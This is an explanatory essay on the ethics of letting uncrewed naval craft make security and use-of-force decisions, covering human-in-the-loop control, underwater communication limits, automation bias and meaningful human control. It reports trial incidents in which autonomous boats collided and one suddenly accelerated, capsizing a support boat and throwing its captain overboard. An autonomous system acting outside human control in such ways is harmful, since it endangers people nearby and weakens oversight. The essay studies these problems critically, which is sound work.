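# The ethics of leaving security decisions at sea to autonomous craft

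## What a security decision at sea is and how a human can be absent from it

Autonomous craft are boats and underwater vehicles that sail without a crew and can choose their own actions for part or all of a mission. Navies use them to patrol straits, track submarines and clear mines, and some have begun to arm them. The ethical debate concerns only what a craft does about somebody who may mean harm. If no person makes that choice at the time, it is unclear who is accountable for a mistake, which legal duties still apply, and whether software can make the judgements that using force requires. Designers also have to decide before the craft sails whose safety comes first when it cannot protect everyone, and they struggle to defend whatever they choose.

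### Security, safety and navigation

A security decision is a choice about how to respond to a suspected deliberate threat. Security is protection against deliberate harm, while safety is protection against mishaps such as storms, fires, groundings and collisions. A boat drifting towards an oil platform with a dead engine is a safety problem, but it becomes a security problem if someone is steering it at the platform. The two cases can look alike on radar for quite a while.

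Navigation is a matter of safety rather than security. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs, set out how vessels keep clear of each other, and they work because nearly everyone at sea wants to avoid a collision. A security decision starts when that assumption becomes doubtful, and conduct that is good for navigation can then be bad for security. *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*, a fact sheet from Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), presents it as a merit that the uncrewed patrol boats respond to traffic predictably, much as a crewed vessel would. That predictability is useful among tankers, but an attacker who knows that a guard boat will always give way can push past it.

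Responses to a suspected threat range from doing nothing to killing. A guard can ignore a contact (an object detected by radar, sonar or a camera), watch it, warn it, follow it, block its path, disable it or attack it. The Singaporean boats are equipped for most of these responses. They have radar for watching, and a siren, strobe light, searchlight and long-range loudspeaker for warning. Their top speed of over 25 knots lets them follow a contact, and their 30-tonne weight lets them block its path. They also have a laser dazzler, which interferes with a person's sight, and a 12.7mm gun.

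The order is only rough, because a 30-tonne hull cutting across the bows of a small boat at speed may drown everyone in it, while a burst of gunfire into empty water may hurt nobody. Ignoring a contact is also a decision, and people can be hurt if the contact turns out to be an attacker. Even a craft that can only watch makes security decisions, because its operators never hear about the boats its software dismisses.

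Saying that a craft "decides" is shorthand. Its software selects among actions that its designers allowed, using rules or training that they fixed before deployment.

### What current craft do by themselves

Singapore's MARSEC ("maritime security") boats are a well-documented example. *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways* (Naval News, 2025) reports that they sailed with two people aboard from 2023 and have patrolled since January 2025 with nobody aboard and two operators on shore. According to Pioneer (2021), the magazine of Singapore's armed forces, one operator plans the patrol, after which the boat drives itself, and the other controls the weapons. The flotilla's commander told Naval News that the arrangement "goes beyond remote control". That seems right for steering, since the boat finds its own way among the more than 1,000 vessels that pass through the Singapore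 Strait each day.

MINDEF also reports over 1,000 hours of autonomous operation at sea "with zero need for human intervention", and 12 million simulated kilometres without a collision. In a footnote to the same fact sheet, the ministry explains that only navigation is autonomous and that people operate the other systems remotely, including audio warnings. The figures therefore measure how well the boats avoid accidents, and a boat could achieve them without its software ever having to distinguish a smuggler from a fisherman. The ministry is also not an independent source, because its own agencies helped to design the boats.

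The British arms company BAE Systems fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre boat built for human crews and demonstrated it in two scenarios, according to Naval Today's *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (2026). In the first, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel and pursued it on its own. In the second, a human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised fire, and the system then aimed and fired the gun from about a kilometre away. Pursuing a suspect is a security decision, so the software made at least one in the first scenario. This account comes from the manufacturer and describes a staged threat, so it doesn't establish how a navy would use such a boat.

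The public knows less about underwater craft. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large vehicles made by the American company Anduril, and quoted the defence minister, Richard Marles, on the "intelligence, surveillance and strike capabilities" they would bring. The contract is worth A$1.7 billion, and Anduril completed the first production vehicle in January 2026, according to Willett (2026), in *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development*. In October 2026 the government showed the supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones that its uncrewed craft might carry. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, identifies the drones as loitering munitions, which circle until they have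 a target and then dive into it, and describes Australian officials as "furtive" about how they will use the vehicle. The list of payloads does not show who would order their release.

A claim about a ship's machinery can easily be mistaken for a claim about its capacity for judgement. An executive at Leidos, which makes the US Navy's 42-metre surface vessel Seahawk, said it can "run for months at a time without maintenance or a crew". The full remark, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, is about the ship's mechanical and electrical systems. The navy has confirmed much less. In October 2026 its acting secretary, Hung Cao, announced that a large uncrewed vessel had deployed with an aircraft carrier's group, and invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Leidos delivered Seahawk unarmed in 2021, and the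 navy has not disclosed how it is now equipped. The identification of the deployed vessel as Seahawk comes from an unnamed source in a Bloomberg report, published by The Straits Times as *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. The same report says the carrier's own personnel operated Seahawk during exercises earlier in the year, so people were in charge of it then, though not necessarily aboard.

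Since 1979, at least one weapon at sea has been able to fire by itself. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) describes CAPTOR, an American mine that consists of a torpedo in a moored launcher. It listens for an approaching enemy submarine and launches the torpedo with no human input at the time. Sparrow and Lucas note that it had caused little international outcry and, up to 2016, no known civilian deaths. CAPTOR stays where it is moored and attacks only submarines, which civilians seldom use, so we can infer little from its record about a roaming craft among fishing boats. But its use does show that navies accepted long ago that a person might choose the place and the kind of target and leave the moment of firing to a device.

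### In, on and out of the loop

Three standard terms describe a human's role. With a human in the loop, the craft can act only after a person has approved each decision. With a human on the loop, the craft acts by itself while a person monitors it and can veto its actions. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part at the time of the decision. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, uses the terms in much this way, but he reserves "in the loop" for a person who is continuously involved and operates the vessel remotely. The BAE demonstration is a reason to prefer the wider sense of "in the loop", because the gun there could not fire until a person agreed, even though nobody was steering or aiming.

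People are still involved when a craft operates with humans out of the loop. Imura locates human control in such cases in the programming, and someone must also have sent the craft to sea. Even a person in or on the loop may lack the influence, understanding or time that writers on the subject require for meaningful human control.

Terms such as "autonomous" fit single decisions better than whole craft. On one patrol in the Singapore Strait, a boat's software may change course for a tanker unprompted, and a minute later an operator on shore may switch on the siren. A newspaper that calls the boat "autonomous" correctly describes only the first decision.

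Three descriptions are often confused. "No crew aboard" describes only where people are. "Remotely operated" means that a person somewhere else works the controls. "No human decides" means that nobody, anywhere, makes the choice at the time. The Star's *Navy deploys unmanned vessels to patrol Singapore's waters* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a MARSEC boat raced alongside a suspicious vessel, sounding its sirens and broadcasting an order to stop. Nobody was on board, but according to MINDEF a person on shore was working the loudspeaker. In BAE's firing trial, a person approved the shot without working the controls. Only CAPTOR fits the third description. The people on the suspicious vessel could hardly have told which of the three applied to the boat beside them.

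Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, doubts that the middle ground between remote control and full autonomy is worth having. He told Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, that a human in the loop needs a reliable link to the weapon, and that anyone who has such a link "might just as well use a remotely piloted system". This argument is a little hasty, because the machine may aim better than a person. BAE claims that its system scored direct hits from about a kilometre, while a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to close to about 500 metres for similar results. If that holds up outside a company's trial, a navy with a perfect link would still have a reason to let the machine aim and the person approve. But Baker is surely right that a person can't approve anything without the link.

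One craft can pass through all these conditions in a night because links fail. An operator may steer it out of harbour by remote control, let it patrol under supervision, then lose contact. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the concern that the controlling ship may itself be sunk, and cites Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's chief of naval operations, on the scale of the problem, which is 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. The navy has no settled answer, and Richards's *Prototype Warfare*, which describes sea trials in 2026 of uncrewed ships from seven companies, lists how commanders can employ them "when communications degrade" among the questions that repeated use with the fleet would only begin to answer.

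When a craft receives nothing from shore, what it does next depends on how it was set up. If it needs approval before it acts, it does nothing further. If it acts unless someone objects, it carries on, and becomes unsupervised without anybody having chosen this for the case in hand. Designers can write a different fallback for either arrangement, such as returning to port or only issuing warnings. In doing so, they make a security decision in advance about people they will never see.

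Larger craft may remove one remedy that now exists, which is putting people aboard to take control. People could still sail on the MARSEC boats, and did for two years. The Spanish shipbuilder Navantia has proposed a 75-metre warship for Britain's navy, still a concept with no price or building date. Thubron reports in *Crewless warship concept pushes autonomous naval warfare closer to reality* that it lacks a bridge and the usual crew spaces. A boarding party would have no obvious place from which to take control of such a ship.

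### Why the sea is different

Sparrow and Lucas trace the distinctive ethics of war at sea to four features. The sea is deadly even in peacetime, and sailors who abandon ship far from land may face almost certain death. People therefore go to sea together and share the fate of their vessel, since an attacker can rarely strike some of them without endangering everyone aboard. The sea is also sparsely populated, and modern sensors distinguish warships from civilian ships more easily than soldiers on land can distinguish fighters from civilians. Yet neutral and warring parties use the same water, because the sea has few landmarks to mark off a war zone and merchant ships and ferries keep sailing in wartime. Seafarers are expected to help anyone lost at sea, including enemies, when they can do so without serious danger to themselves. This expectation grew out of the danger and the shared life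 aboard, and it has no direct counterpart on land. Sparrow and Lucas explain it as a kind of social insurance, because everyone who sails is safer if everyone can count on rescue.

The two authors warn against exaggerating the contrast with land, and one of their four features applies much less well to peacetime security than to war. Telling a warship from a freighter may well be easy, but the suspect near a port or a gas field is more likely to be a small boat of a kind that thousands of harmless people own, and its shape and engine noise don't reveal what its crew intends.

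### An invented case

The following case is invented. An uncrewed patrol craft guards an offshore platform where people live and work. It carries a loudspeaker, lights and a gun, and a person on shore supervises it. One night the link fails, and nobody on shore or on the platform can reach the craft. The cause might be a fault, the weather or deliberate jamming. Soon after, a fast boat without lights approaches the platform, and the craft's camera shows four people in it. They do not answer a warning.

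They may be attackers. They may also be smugglers who want only to get past, fishermen with a dead battery and no radio, or people in trouble who are making for the only lights they can see. The four need not all be there for the same reason, and one of them may be at the wheel under threat. Several groups have their safety at stake:

- the four people in the boat, whom gunfire or a collision could put into the water at night with no crew nearby to pull them out;
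- the workers on the platform, who cannot move it and cannot quickly leave it;
- the crews of supply boats, fishing vessels and passing ships within reach of stray shots, or of a fire on the platform;
- the lifeboat and helicopter crews who would come out afterwards;
- people along the coast, if damage to the platform released oil or gas.

The operator on shore is in no physical danger, and nobody is aboard the patrol craft. A human guard aboard might fire out of fear for his life, and that fear might excuse him. If the boat rams the patrol craft and does nothing else, the owner loses some equipment.

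## The reasons for leaving the human out

The most familiar reason for sending craft to sea without people is safety. In the invented case, no guard drowns if the fast boat rams the patrol craft. People also give four other reasons: a link to shore may be impossible, a signal may reveal a hidden craft, an attack may come too fast for anyone to approve a response, and software may judge better than tired or frightened people. These arguments rest on different premises, and a good reason to keep people off the boat may not be a reason to keep them out of the decision.

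### Sparing the crew

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the best-known case for sparing crews in 2010 with his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, a commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser adds the factual premise that uncrewed aircraft protect their pilots without hindering them from acting justly, and concludes that militaries have a duty to use them.

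The factual premise is, if anything, stronger at sea. Sparrow and Lucas call submarine operations "notoriously dangerous" and say there is arguably a moral imperative to take crews out of them wherever possible. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) lists the ordinary hazards of seafaring, including erratic hours, chemicals, machinery and piracy. It adds that taking everyone off a ship removes people both as victims of accidents and as a cause of them.

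But the principle concerns where people are, not who makes the decisions. The operators of Singapore's patrol boats sit on shore and would be no safer if software made every choice. Strawser himself was writing about drone aircraft, which pilots fly from the ground. The exception is when the radio link's range is so short that operators have to control the boat from a ship nearby. The people on that ship are in danger, and a boat that decided for itself would let them keep their distance.

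Critics focus on the proviso about not making the world worse. Olsthoorn reports the objection that states use drones where they would never send a crewed aircraft, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. A drone may kill fewer bystanders than a crewed aircraft would on the same mission, but still more than if there had been no mission. Sparrow and Lucas note that armed uncrewed boats could take up "aggressive forward postures" without risk to a crew. A government that would hesitate to station sailors off a rival's port might station uncrewed boats there and cause more confrontations. The objection is a prediction about how governments behave, and Olsthoorn supports it with examples rather than a count. It applies equally to remotely operated and autonomous boats.

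Another worry is that the danger moves to bystanders. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this risk transfer, and Olsthoorn illustrates it with the Kosovo war of 1999, which killed about 500 civilians and nobody on NATO's side. Bombing from lower altitudes would have been more precise but more dangerous for the pilots. Michael Walzer, the best-known modern theorist of just war, holds that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths even at some added risk to themselves. Olsthoorn replies that drones can remove this trade-off, because an uncrewed aircraft can fly low and slow and give its operators a better view. Refusing to use them might endanger civilians merely to prove the soldiers' valour.

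That reply should also apply to an empty patrol boat, which can go close and wait, but whether it does so depends on its orders. An owner who wants to save an expensive boat could set it to fire early, which would shift risk from the crew to the fishermen in front of it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will do so. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022), in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, suggest that a navy may owe its own personnel the least risky equipment, but warn that this conclusion can change once civilians and opposing troops are also considered.

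### Where messages cannot get through

The case for leaving the human out is stronger under water, because seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to about 37 per cent of its initial value. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical conductivity of seawater as 4 siemens per metre, which makes the skin depth roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. The skin depth is therefore 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz, 25 centimetres at a megahertz, and about a centimetre or less at the frequencies that satellites use.

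Light does better, but its range is too short. Omeke and colleagues report optical links of more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres in the best conditions, but ranges of only 10 to 20 metres in typical ocean water and a few metres or even centimetres in turbid coastal water, where many ports are.

That leaves sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes 10 seconds to travel 15 kilometres, so a question and its answer take 20 seconds, plus the time people need to consider them. Radio in air covers the same distance in a twenty-thousandth of a second. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives acoustic links a range of up to 20 kilometres. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives tens or hundreds of kilometres for the lowest frequencies, but low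 frequencies carry little data.

*Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives a typical rate of 1 to 10 kilobits per second for an underwater acoustic link, at which a 100-kilobyte photograph takes between 80 seconds and 13 minutes to send. Omeke and colleagues give 10 to 100 kilobits per second, which probably reflects shorter distances. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the seabed can arrive more than a tenth of a second late and smear the signal, and noise from ships' engines drowns out part of what remains. The link is therefore likely to be poor near a busy harbour, where a guard would most need it.

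A buoy or vessel near the surface must also convert a message from sound to radio before it can reach shore. Engineers have hardly studied how well this conversion works in real seas, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026). An owner guarding one port or platform could at least install several buoys in advance, but nobody can do that for a vehicle roaming an ocean.

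A surface craft can communicate by radio more easily than a submerged one because its antenna is in the air. Its signal reaches the shore in about a quarter of a second, even through a geostationary satellite about 36,000 kilometres up. But Sparrow, writing mainly about aircraft in *Robots and Respect*, points out that satellite capacity limits how many remotely piloted craft can operate in one area, and that an enemy can jam the signals or attack the satellites. He expects military satellites to be among the first targets in a war between major powers. In peacetime, a surface craft rarely loses its link, so the risk is a reason to give it a sensible fallback, but hardly to leave people out from the start.

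The argument is stronger under water, but it still proves less than it seems to. A "yes" or "no" needs only a few bits, so an officer 15 kilometres away could authorise an attack within half a minute. But the link can't carry the evidence, so the officer would have to rely on the software's own summary, and people tend to trust such summaries too much. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control is not viable in some maritime applications, and that seems right for an attack by a distant underwater vehicle.

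A lack of human contact doesn't by itself justify letting a vehicle decide to use force. Tärnholm and Liwång imagine two small underwater vehicles that each spend three weeks without human contact. One is unarmed and records the ships entering and leaving an enemy harbour, then brings the information home. The other is armed and attacks designated ships there. Only the armed vehicle needs software that decides to use force. To justify letting it make that decision, a navy has to show that nobody can be reached, that the attack is worth making, and that no crewed vessel could reasonably make it.

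### Staying hidden

An uncrewed submersible may need to operate without human control even when a communications link is available. Sparrow and Lucas argue that any emission risks revealing a submersible's presence and position, which it depends on keeping secret, and that an effective uncrewed submersible must therefore be able to operate autonomously. Crewed submarines keep silent for the same reason, but they have a captain aboard who can make decisions.

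The case for removing the human is strongest for submarines, because two arguments combine. Having a captain and crew aboard would put them at risk, and control by an operator on shore would break the silence the submarine needs, so only software is left to make the decision. Either argument alone would still allow a human to decide, from shore or on board.

However, an uncrewed vehicle that must not transmit can still receive orders without giving itself away. Navies broadcast to submerged submarines at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate some metres of water, and a vehicle near the surface could pick up an order to attack or to come home. The person who sent the order would not know what the vehicle had just detected, so they could start or stop a mission but not judge a target. Secrecy also matters less at the moment of attack, because launching a torpedo makes noise. Asking permission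 just before the launch might give the target a short warning and let it escape, but it would not expose the vehicle during its weeks of patrolling.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to peacetime security, because a guard is usually meant to be seen. A hidden vehicle might be useful for catching someone who tampers with a cable, but it could record the ship and report later without using force.

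### Too little time

Sparrow also argues from the pace of combat. Modern weapons can force people to decide within seconds, using information from several sources, and people are already near the limit of what they can process. He suggests that in future only autonomous weapons may react fast enough to survive. His clearest example is combat between aircraft. At sea, the argument is stronger for defence against missiles than against boats, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, while a boat doing 40 knots takes about 12 minutes.

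Warships already carry guns for defence against missiles, such as the American Phalanx system, which Arkin cites in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* and which can search for, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself. Against small boats, the time available depends on when someone first notices them. If the patrol craft in the invented case detects the unlit boat two kilometres away and approaching at 40 knots, a supervisor has a little over a minute and a half to respond. That is tight but usable for one alert person supervising one boat, and much less usable for someone supervising ten. Sparrow and Lucas describe American software that lets a single supervisor oversee several boats as they swarm to intercept a vessel. In such cases, the shortage of time comes partly from the navy's own staffing decision.

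Sparrow's point about survival is also odd when applied to an empty boat, since only equipment would be lost. The need for speed is a strong reason to let software fire when an attack endangers people, such as the workers on the platform or the crew of a nearby ship. It is almost no reason when the craft is defending only itself, or when a navy can choose when to launch its own attack.

### Judging better than people

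Arkin, a roboticist who works on such systems, makes the bolder claim that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He calls the human record in battle "dismal" and attributes much of it to fear, anger, revenge and frustration, which a machine need not have. A machine can hold its fire when unsure, since it doesn't have to protect itself. It can also draw on more sensors than a person can and combine what they detect faster.

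Arkin says a machine can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. He reports that this error is thought to have led the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. If a machine would make fewer such mistakes, he argues, using it would save civilians and might even be obligatory.

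Arkin himself attached the "if" to his argument. He expects machines to reach this standard in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily", and he had tested his own prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Sparrow thinks Arkin still underestimates the difficulty, because telling a legitimate target from an illegitimate one depends on context, and often on politics.

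Even if Arkin is right about the machines, some of the advantages he lists come from taking the crew off the boat and don't require taking humans out of the decision. An operator on shore has no more reason than software to shoot first out of fear, and Olsthoorn suggests that distant drone pilots may also be less prone to frustration, peer pressure and revenge. Remote operators can still get bored, though. Sparrow describes routine drone operations as extremely dull, with fatigue and error a significant cause of accidents. Arkin's case for replacing remote operators therefore rests on their tiredness, fixed ideas and slow handling of information.

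These human weaknesses are real. Machines can avoid them, but a particular machine may not. Software trained on certain kinds of boat may force an unfamiliar one into a category it already has, an error similar to scenario fulfillment. Trials are needed to show whether it makes fewer mistakes than a tired person.

### What the trials have measured

Some of the trials have gone badly at a much simpler level. Reuters obtained videos of a US Navy test off California in July 2025, and Station HYPO's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reproduces its account. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat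 Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

The same Reuters investigation, as carried by Dawn, describes an accident a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing an autonomous BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. An anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both incidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The navy and both companies declined to comment.

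Neither accident involved a judgement about a threat, so they don't refute Arkin. They do count against the assumption that a craft without a crew puts none of its owner's people at risk, since people still have to tow, launch and repair it. They also show that a craft can fail to avoid a motionless boat, and avoiding one is much easier than working out what the people in a moving boat intend. But Reuters doesn't report how many hours the boats had run, so we can't calculate an error rate from the two accidents.

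Singapore's figures have the opposite gap, since they include hours but no failures. The 1,000 hours at sea without human intervention are limited evidence even about navigation. When an event has not happened in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The record is therefore compatible with one necessary intervention about every 330 hours, or about 26 a year for a boat on constant patrol. The 12 million simulated kilometres may narrow that range, but only as far as the simulation resembles the strait.

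Testing Arkin's argument would require presenting crews, remote operators and software with the same contacts, in the same weather and at the same hours of the night, and recording how often each attacked a harmless boat and how often each let an attacker through.

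## Human control during a mission and by orders given beforehand

Even if software did better in such a comparison, many people would still want a human being to decide. This is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons that nobody has precisely defined, partly because people want it for different purposes. Some hope that a person will catch the machine's mistakes, while others want somebody who can fairly be held responsible for a death. Albrecht and colleagues complain that writers often don't say which purpose they mean. The difference matters because an arrangement can provide someone to blame without preventing any deaths.

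### Two accounts of meaningful control

Albrecht and colleagues, most of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, require the operator to be significantly involved in the decision and to have the expertise to assess what the system proposes. This rules out an operator who approves a shot but can't tell a fishing boat from an attack boat, as well as an expert who learns of the shot only afterwards. They want a person to be close enough to each weighty decision to be genuinely responsible for it.

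On this account, people have less control the further they are from individual decisions. A human in the loop has the best chance of exercising control, and a human on the loop may be enough where less is at stake. People who decide only when and how to use a craft have no meaningful control over what it does afterwards, as would be the case with the CAPTOR mine.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the philosophy of free will and give less weight to where the human operator is placed. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. If the people in a suspect boat raise their hands, a decent guard has a reason to hold fire. A craft that would then hold fire tracks that reason,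 even if nobody is watching. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that control in this sense depends mainly on how well a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and much less on whether anyone operates it directly. An operator who can steer a craft and fire its weapons but can't see the raised hands therefore has little control in this sense, despite having plenty in the engineer's sense.

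Under the second condition, tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome they could not control at the time if they were responsible at some earlier point. A drunk driver can't steer properly, but he could have stopped drinking before he picked up the keys. Likewise, a commander who understood what a craft would do and sent it anyway can be responsible for what it does while out of contact. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) adds that such a person must be capable, knowledgeable and aware of their role. A pedestrian at a crossing can influence an automated car and still be a poor candidate for controlling it. Similarly, the people in a suspicious boat may trigger the patrol craft's response by the way they steer, without knowing it.

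The two accounts disagree about the mine. Albrecht and colleagues would have to say that no one has meaningful control of it after launch. On the other account, an officer who lays it fully understanding what it will attack may well satisfy the tracing condition. But the mine meets the tracking condition poorly, because it responds to an approaching submarine and to almost nothing else that might matter to the officer, such as a ceasefire signed the following week.

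Tracking seems closer to what we should want from a machine, but it is much harder to verify. An inspector can check whether an operator had a live picture and half a minute to look at it, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons a craft should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that the condition isn't morally neutral, because somebody must first decide whose reasons count. People who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a particular craft meets it, as the owners of an oil platform and a fishing boat probably would.

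### Approving without deciding

An operator may have to approve everything a craft does and still decide nothing, because they lack the knowledge or time to assess what they approve. Albrecht and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and compare it to pressing a button every time a light comes on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, attributes it to excessive speed, lack of access to the underlying data, and institutions that reward speed over verification. Better equipment won't fix the last of these, because operators will still rubber-stamp if their navy ranks them by how many contacts they clear in an hour.

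An expert with enough time may still fall into automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, even against one's own better judgement. Albrecht and colleagues cite *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that reports an experiment with student volunteers. In a simple simulated flight, the students watched gauges that were always accurate and had to respond to certain readings. One group worked unaided, while the other had a usually reliable computer that monitored the same gauges and prompted them to act.

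On a few occasions, the computer gave no prompt when it should have. The unaided students responded correctly to about 97 per cent of these events, and those using the computer to only about 59 per cent. On a few other occasions, the computer recommended the wrong action. The students using it followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, although their gauges showed that it was wrong.

The participants were students and no lives depended on their decisions, so the percentages can't be applied to a naval control room. The experiment also doesn't show that people do worse overall with a computer's help, since a computer that rarely errs may prevent more mistakes than it causes. But it weakens the case for relying on human approval as a safeguard. People are asked to approve attacks so that they can stop the wrong ones, and the participants stopped only about a third of the computer's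 wrong recommendations.

People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct information from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in Arkin's example of scenario fulfillment. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Members of the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They radioed it repeatedly and got no answer. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, while the ship's Aegis combat system recorded that it was climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, authorised the missiles, which hit the airliner about seven minutes after take-off. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed, and it too suspected that stress had distorted the crew's reading of the data.

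The case also creates a problem for definitions of control. Rogers was a trained expert and was as involved in the decision as anyone could be. If that counts as meaningful human control, then such control is compatible with killing 290 civilians by mistake. He had only minutes to decide and his crew was giving him false reports, but haste and bad information are common in battle. Denying that he had control for those reasons would set a stricter standard than navies have ever demanded of their captains. It seems better to accept that Rogers had control, and that control mainly ensures that somebody can answer for the decision. We can learn little from one disaster about whether control also makes decisions better, since nobody keeps a comparable record of the times when a captain sensibly held fire.

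### What control costs

Albrecht and colleagues think that adding a human to a highly autonomous craft creates a dilemma. If the human really assesses each decision, the craft loses the speed and independence it was built for. If the craft keeps those advantages, the human can only approve decisions the craft has already made. They describe a circle in which engineers take people out of a task to gain speed or safety, find that nobody is responsible any more, and put people back in.

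Suppose a supervisor needs one minute to assess a suspicious contact properly and each patrol boat reports one every five minutes. One boat takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, and five boats take up all of it. With ten boats, two contacts arrive every minute. The supervisor can give each one 30 seconds, half the time needed, or take the full minute and let the queue grow by one contact a minute.

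By the same numbers, the dilemma seems less absolute than Albrecht and colleagues make it sound when they call it "impossible" to have both strict control and the benefits of high autonomy. A supervisor with two boats would be busy only two fifths of the time and could assess every contact properly. The owner would save less on staff but keep the main benefit, which is that no crew is in danger. Where contacts are few and the link is good, as around many ports, real control is possible, though expensive. The dilemma is much harder to escape for a swarm, for defence against missiles, or for a distant underwater vehicle.

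Even with time and a good link, a supervisor on shore knows less than a captain on the bridge. Albrecht and colleagues point out that people aboard notice the ship's motion, odd sounds and unusual vibrations, much of which today's sensors can't fully capture. They accept that someone without this information may still intervene meaningfully, though less safely. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, describes meaningful human control as a requirement that nobody has yet validated as a working interface. It calls for studies with real operators and says an override command must reach the craft over the connection that operators will actually have. A trial with a perfect link would test a form of control that operators lose when the link is jammed.

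Albrecht and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous weapons are unjustifiable if responsibility is non-negotiable when a weapon kills and only meaningful human control can secure it. For such cases, they recommend either decision support, in which a person makes the decision from the start and software supplies information, or a team in which software does only the parts that raise no serious moral question. Where less is at stake, they would accept a highly autonomous vessel once somebody has clearly shown that it is safe enough. A craft that maps the seabed could qualify, and perhaps one that only monitors passing ships.

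This is a sensible way to divide the cases, but each half has a weakness. The recommended alternative, decision support, is roughly what the Vincennes had, and it doesn't protect anyone from automation bias either. The argument also depends on the claim that only a person close to each decision can fill a responsibility gap, where blame seems due but nobody deserves it. Anyone who accepts tracing will reply that a person who decided carefully last week can be responsible for what happens tonight.

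### Commanding instead of controlling

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They argue that the demand for control is based on the idea of a machine with little autonomy and a human who micro-manages it, and that it keeps armed forces from using what newer machines can do. Many Western armed forces already say they follow mission command, in which a leader sets out the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people can exercise their judgement before they deploy a weapon. It also argues that some minimum of human agency is necessary, whatever we call it.

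An autonomous craft can't be commanded just like a human subordinate, who can use the purpose of an order to decide what to do when circumstances change. A lieutenant who finds that the bridge she was supposed to hold has collapsed can ask herself what her captain wanted it for. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them answer "Yes and No". A commander who can't rely on a craft to understand the purpose of an order has to specify much more in advance, and then needs a way to check the instructions for mistakes.

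Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on that problem since the 1990s. The fullest account is *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020). Raytheon, which makes missiles, paid for the study, and Wu is one of its engineers, so the authors' optimism about armed craft deserves some caution. Their guiding idea, stated as a precept in the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, is that properly checked orders can make commanders confident that craft will do what they are told to do and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

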